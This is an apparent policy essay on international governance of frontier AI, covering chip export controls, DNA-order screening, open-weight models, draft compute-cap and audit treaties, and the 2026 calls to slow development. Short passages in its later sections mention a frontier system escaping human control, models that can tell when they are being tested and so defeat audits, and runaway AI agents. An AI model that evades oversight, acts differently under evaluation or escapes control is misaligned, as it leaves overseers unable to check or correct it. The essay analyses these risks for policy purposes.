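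Controls on chips can slow the training of new models and make the largest existing ones harder to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so just holding them in memory requires 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own that much hardware. Many could rent it, but cloud companies could check who their customers are. But this obstacle doesn't last. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of the leading models within a year or less.

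### Physical chokepoints and stronger defences

An AI model can explain how to make a pathogen, but someone still has to obtain materials and do the work. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. There are far fewer DNA companies than users of AI models, and screening works the same way whether the instructions came from a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

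Screening DNA orders is still voluntary in many countries. If 95 of 100 companies screen perfectly, a buyer who picks one at random will probably be stopped, but a buyer who knows the other five can order from them. Laboratories can also print short pieces of DNA on their own machines, so the makers of those machines would have to build in the same checks. AI can help people disguise orders too. In a 2025 study led by Microsoft researchers, AI-designed variants of toxic proteins got past screening software. After the makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work. Screening therefore needs regular testing and a law that covers every supplier, but both are much easier to arrange than getting everyone with a copy of a model to behave well.

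Governments can also restrict dangerous laboratory techniques. China's draft export rules would ban the transfer of methods for making pathogens more dangerous through genetic changes or repeated culturing, alongside its controls on AI.

Cyberattacks have no such physical step, so defences matter more, and open models can help with them. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Both views are plausible, and the balance will differ between organisations. A technology company with good engineers may gain from having the same tools as its attackers,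 while a small hospital needs someone else to find the flaws and install the fixes.

### The duty to police one's own territory

No treaty could bind every owner of a model directly, but states can make each government responsible for what people do on its territory. There is precedent for this. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, which concerned mines, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. In 2004 the UN Security Council went further with Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to prohibit non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to control the materials. CFG notes that governments cited the resolution in their statement at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

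For AI, a state's duty could include investigating attacks that come from domestic servers, requiring DNA companies to screen orders, and making cloud companies cut off customers who use a model for crime. This would reduce the number of responsible parties from millions of users to 193 UN members. But if each state independently had a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance that all would succeed is only 14 per cent. Some would fail because they lack investigators or laboratories, so help with training and equipment may achieve more than threats. The Corfu Channel principle also applies only when a government knows about the activity, and a government has little chance of noticing a model running on a private computer.

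Such a duty would suit Beijing's stated interests. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026) quote a commerce ministry spokesperson who justified the draft controls partly by the danger that non-state groups could obtain AI tools for writing malicious code. The United States has similar fears.

### The case for open models

Restricting open models would have drawbacks. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research, and it points out that organisations can run an open model privately, adapt it to their work and rely on it without worrying that the supplier will change or discontinue it. Open models are also cheaper. An attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with the comparable closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lower prices help attackers as well as legitimate users, such as a hospital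 that wants an assistant for its staff.

Publishing a model also solves part of the verification problem. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues that researchers in any country can inspect an open-weight model and test whether it meets a shared standard, without trusting the developer or building special facilities. Roberts similarly wrote in 2019 that transparency might help states inspect each other's publicly available code. American and Chinese institutes can run the same test on the same published file and compare their results, but they cannot tell from it which altered versions people are running or what either government keeps secret.

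China has strong reasons to defend openness. Its companies won users around the world by publishing models, and in July Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports. That month 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. The October draft is less of a reversal than it may look, because it exempts technology that is already public, and Xie and Huang report that exports through open-source release could get automatic licences, with further help for members of the new organisation. But the draft would let Beijing decide which models leave the country, so critics can reasonably suspect that commercial and diplomatic advantage matters as much as safety.

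Countries without leading laboratories have the most to lose from a general ban. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* (2026) reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it appeared in March, is built on DeepSeek V3, and that Singapore's Sea-Lion is built on Alibaba's Qwen. These countries can keep using and adapting the weights they have, whatever Washington or Beijing decides, but they depend on foreign companies for the next version. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) describes the same uncertainty for Indian businesses.

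These countries would also have to carry out many of the rules that only work if nearly every country takes part, such as screening DNA orders and pursuing criminals who use local servers. They have less reason to pay for this if the leading powers keep the useful models for themselves. They would more easily accept a limit on publishing the few models with clearly dangerous abilities, combined with cheap access to the rest, than a general ban on open weights.

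## Which dangers would still need binding limits?

To make the case for a treaty, defenders of AI arms control need to identify only one danger that is severe, that a single violator could cause, and that weaker rules would probably fail to prevent.

### Who sets the rules, and at what stage

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) classifies ways of governing a powerful technology by who enforces the rules and whether the rules apply to its development, spread or use.

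| | Professions and companies | National governments | International bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Development** | Researchers limit their own work | States cap a technology by law | An agency monitors development and can stop it |
| **Spread** | Norms about what to publish | Export controls and non-proliferation agreements | One international body holds the technology |
| **Use** | Professional good practice | Licences and national standards | An international regulator |

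Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example of professional self-restraint is the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where scientists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Researchers depended on one another's good opinion, and the rules let their work continue. But self-regulation did not prevent a scientist from later producing gene-edited babies, and a conference modelled on Asilomar produced principles for AI but no concrete measures. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that professional norms help a little but fail when breaking them would make a company very rich or shift the balance of power. They cite the Viennese workers who marched for peace on May Day 1914, many of whom joined marches for war three months later.

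National standards have the force of law, and they suit the use of AI. If France protects its citizens' privacy and the United States does not, most of the harm falls on Americans. National standards are less suited to the development of AI, because a country that relaxes its rules may gain a lead while others share the danger. Each government then has a reason to relax its own rules, and many exempt their security services from them anyway.

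Emery-Xu and colleagues see a strong historical precedent for only one multilateral arrangement for military technology, which they call NPT+ (non-proliferation plus norms of use). A few powers keep the technology, stop it from spreading, agree among themselves how to use it, and compensate everyone else, for example by offering advanced models through an online service. Great powers accept this more readily than a cap because it protects their position, and tracking chips across borders is less intrusive than inspecting laboratories. But support tends to weaken over time because excluded countries resent what they give up, companies want to sell to them, and great powers overlook violations by their friends.

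NPT+ is enough only if the incentive to take risks levels off. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a first strike, extra warheads added little, which made limits easier to agree on. If each more capable AI system still brings an advantage that seems worth some danger, the club's members will keep racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues would then look to verified restrictions on development, which they would also consider if AI spread too easily for any club to contain.

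They are not optimistic about such restrictions. They find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The powers that gave up biological weapons had nuclear ones, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once missile defence began to look workable. This is a serious objection, but few treaties could count as a counterexample, because a sceptic can usually name a substitute afterwards. For example, the naval powers of the 1920s capped battleships, then the main measure of strength at sea, but a sceptic could answer that they still had cruisers and aircraft.

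Their last option is an international monopoly, which the American Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed for atomic energy in 1946. Monitors would not have to judge what each country's laboratories were training, but anyone who captured the organisation would gain enormous power. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to say which option is most feasible.

### Two draft treaties

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation known for warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main rules would be:

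- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
- Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors have continuing physical access at first.
- Governments prohibit research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.
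- Members use export controls and sanctions against countries that stay out, and may go further to disrupt a dangerous project.

The draft would let people keep using existing models, but its cap on compute is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that limit.

The research ban is meant to keep small clusters from becoming dangerous as training gets more efficient. If each H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an unmonitored cluster of that size poses little threat at first. But if training becomes three times more efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the same capability would need only about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP after four years, which the same 16 chips could reach in nine days. A cap without a research ban would therefore soon require monitoring very small clusters,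 and eventually home computers.

Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could help check compliance. American courts may be a bigger obstacle. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the constitutional right to free speech probably protects a model's algorithms, though not its weights. It calls a system for classifying AI research a "classic prior restraint", meaning censorship before publication, which American courts rarely permit.

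Proponents of the draft concede that it would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the United States' lead, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. They also concede that inspections could leak secrets and that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race is worse on all the most important counts, including abuse of power, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might be accountable to nobody. They accept that the political will does not exist yet and suggest building up in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. These first steps are much the same as the measures that others propose instead of arms control.

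*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) suggests a conditional treaty that would halt development only when auditors find a serious problem. Crossing a compute threshold would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

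There is no agreement on where to put the threshold, and the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 10,000. The exact figure matters less in a conditional treaty, because crossing it brings an audit instead of a ban. But the outcome then depends on what auditors can establish, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations cannot yet certify a model as safe. A model that cannot do the tasks in a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that can do them is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer questions about biology, for instance, without being able to help a novice make a weapon.

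The burden of proof could therefore matter more than any number in the treaty. The institutes would stop few training runs if they had to prove danger, but requiring developers to prove safety could make the same treaty close to a ban, because nobody can prove that the most capable systems are safe. The present network of institutes would also need a mandate to stop developers' work, which it now lacks, and would need to add China as a member.

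### Mixing binding rules with standards

Other proposals combine arms control with standards. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that both the development and the deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Constraints on development resemble arms control, while independent audits are the usual way to enforce a standard. Any such combination would still need an agreed test, and none exists for the most dangerous abilities.

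In *Arms Control Today*, Shaw and colleagues propose no new binding limits. They would keep the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as the legal foundation and create a standing forum where AI laboratories, governments and weapons experts develop common standards and thresholds. More than 100 experts met at Asilomar in April 2026 to start the process. The organisers published seven principles, including meaningful human control over the use of nuclear weapons and a rule that AI must not enable attacks on nuclear or biological facilities. They plan a second conference for April 2027.

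This division of labour makes sense, because a country that uses AI to develop a biological weapon already violates the convention. But a forum of experts cannot make up for the convention's lack of inspectors. What Emery-Xu and colleagues doubted about the original Asilomar model also applies here. A company that ignored the forum's standards would lose its peers' respect, but that loss may matter less to it than a commercial lead.

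### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026, employees of AI companies asked governments in an open letter to "pace" frontier development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar appeal on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it.

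Outside evaluators can warn the public, but they do not slow a company down. Even the executives who want slower frontier development left it to coordination with others. Competition gives them a reason apart from profit. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps two years. An executive whose company is ahead may also benefit from a slower race, so outsiders should treat calls for a slowdown as evidence of concern but not of willingness to make sacrifices for restraint.

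Neither government has agreed to slow down. At the end of September, the Associated Press reported that Donald Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. China has been less explicit, but according to Lewis, Beijing also seemed to see no need for a pause. The headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) adds that readers should not count the two leaders out either. Public opinion is one reason not to rule out a slowdown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

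Some experts doubt that governments should impose a slower pace now. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want governments to define the point at which automated AI research would pose severe risks. If companies crossed it, governments would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. But Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of a slower pace outweigh the drawbacks, and they worry about clumsy regulation. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, conclude instead that AI leaders’ warnings require urgent international legal efforts.

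One result so far is another voluntary promise, the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which Canada, France and several other governments signed alongside companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies agreed to some independent testing, early warnings, and shutting down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau approved of the text but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up.

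A government can stop a model quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch them off for everyone, and the public did not get Fable 5 back for 18 days. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for an agency with a statutory process, because the order was opaque and, by Anthropic's account, did not specify the security concern. The Pentagon had been in a public dispute with the company since March, which made it harder to rule out a political motive. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits or ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law when Tam summarised them in *United States*.

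Voluntary restraint has therefore worked when a company found a fault in its own model and could accept a delay. It has not yet slowed frontier AI development as a whole, even in a year when leading developers called for a slowdown.

### Accidental military escalation

A false warning or a runaway AI agent could draw two governments into a war that neither wants. A norm of human control over nuclear launches, together with a channel for reporting incidents, could plausibly contain this danger if both sides received the facts in time and still preferred peace. Timely reporting is not yet assured. In mid-November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the emergency mechanism Washington and Beijing had discussed in September was not operational.

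A cap on training would add little protection, because even a small model can misread a radar signal and the danger depends on what armed forces connect it to. Limits on deployment would be more relevant. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that deployment is easier to monitor than development and that states can respond to a breach faster. But these advantages apply mainly to visible weapons, not to software inside a command post.

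The main weakness of this approach is that some escalation is deliberate. Shaw and colleagues warn that AI could persuade leaders that they have a brief advantage or an opportunity to escalate. A hotline does little to help a government whose rival expects to win by striking first. Preventing such a strike would require limits on whatever creates the advantage, and those limits are much harder to negotiate.

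### Misuse by small groups

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a small American drug company that used AI to look for toxic molecules. Within hours it had 40,000 candidates, many predicted to be far more toxic than the nerve agent VX. The company meant no harm, and making a molecule takes much more than designing it. But its specialised program needed so little compute that it would have fallen below every proposed threshold.

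A norm does not restrain people who intend to break it, so at least some rules have to bind the companies that such people depend on. The weakest plausible arrangement is a set of national laws, built on a common standard, that require DNA suppliers to screen orders and developers to test models before publishing them. This would be a narrow form of non-proliferation that does not need a cap on AI development. A biosecurity initiative cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues found that 94 per cent of countries have no national oversight of dual-use research. If the same share holds among the UN's 193 members, about 180 of them would have no such oversight to build on.

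This approach assumes that making a weapon still takes something scarce. That assumption is safe for nuclear weapons, because AI cannot supply fissile material, but it is weaker for biological weapons. Shaw and colleagues point to cloud laboratories, which let customers run experiments remotely, so a screening law would have to cover these laboratories as well.

Poorer countries have good reason to suspect that rules against terrorists will also hold back their own industries. NPT+ addresses this concern by promising access to the benefits, but access to an online model is easy to withdraw. In June, a single letter from Washington led to two leading models becoming unavailable worldwide. The promise would be more credible if several countries hosted the models, or if the treaty limited the grounds for cutting a member off, though either change would loosen the controls a little.

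### Loss of control over a frontier system

If a frontier system escaped human control, the harm might spread beyond the country that built it, and one careless developer could be enough to cause it. Voluntary promises are poorly suited to this danger. CNA reports that the signatories of the White House Accord are supposed to announce, by 31 December 2026, a process to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That commitment is useful, but it covers only six companies, all American, and they can abandon it.

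Countries other than the two leaders could apply some pressure. LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, suggest that states such as India, Japan and Brazil make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits. This would affect companies that want to sell there, but not a government laboratory or a model that gets out during training.

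The weakest instrument that could plausibly work is therefore a conditional treaty that includes at least the United States and China and requires developers to show that a large training run is safe. Such a treaty depends on auditors recognising a dangerous system before it can do damage, which is doubtful while models can often tell when someone is testing them. If auditors cannot do this, the remaining choice is a cap like the one Scher and colleagues propose. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, in the magazine Persuasion, reaches that conclusion directly, on the grounds that no technical solution is in sight.

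History supports this kind of limit more than Emery-Xu and colleagues allow. By their own account, biological weapons had limited military value partly because they could harm the side that used them. An AI system that nobody can control could also harm its user. Governments that believed this would give up less by agreeing to a limit than they would with a reliable weapon, but governments that thought they could control the system would disagree.

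A cap could also make matters worse if it failed. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that limits would keep many rivals close together, all within reach of the next advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent without a treaty, 2 per cent if a halt holds, and 15 per cent if the halt collapses and everyone races from the same starting line. If h is the chance that the halt holds, it reduces the danger only when

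2h + 15(1 − h) < 10,

which means that h must be above about 38 per cent. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is intolerable. This supports taking strong action, but it does not show that a particular treaty would lower the risk.

Members could also misuse the power to stop a training run, for example by claiming a safety problem to delay a competitor. The June order shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such a claim when the evidence is secret. A treaty could require the institutes to share their evidence with the developer, and could make any pause expire unless they renew it. A company might still lose its lead during a short pause.

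### A race for lasting advantage

Norms are least reliable when a state expects to gain a lead that nobody can reverse. Non-proliferation does not help much either, since the states in the race are the ones that already have the technology. The minimum that could work is a verified limit on the largest training runs in the United States and China, and later in any country that catches up.

Such a limit holds only if

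time to detect a breach + time to stop it < time to gain a decisive lead.

The first quantity could be very small if inspectors were already in the data centres, because expelling them would reveal the breach at once. The second is the problem, because a country with 100,000 monitored chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than 12 days. Such a run would be 100 times the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and sanctions do not work that quickly. Scher and colleagues recognise this danger. Dismantling the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might extend the time to a decade or more, but people would lose much of their access to existing AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a cruder solution for an international monopoly: building its data centres where any major power could destroy them. They think other arrangements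 could use the same idea, though with more political difficulty.

The strongest objection is that any limit changes who wins. A cap at today's frontier would preserve the leader's position, while a lower one would erase it, as Scher and colleagues admit for the United States. The American and Chinese governments will each suspect the other of wanting a treaty for this reason. Lewis already suspects Beijing of this, and American policy gives China similar grounds for suspicion. Fist and colleagues recommend both diplomacy and extending America's lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. In November the United States and nine partners agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, and China's foreign ministry objected to exclusive groupings.

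Equal limits that both sides can check would best answer these suspicions. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, think verification could let the two countries cooperate on more risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a government to accept limits more readily while it is unsure whether it will win the race. But on Ansari's estimate, chips with the necessary monitoring features would not be widespread before late 2031. By then, one side may be confident of winning and no longer interested in a limit.
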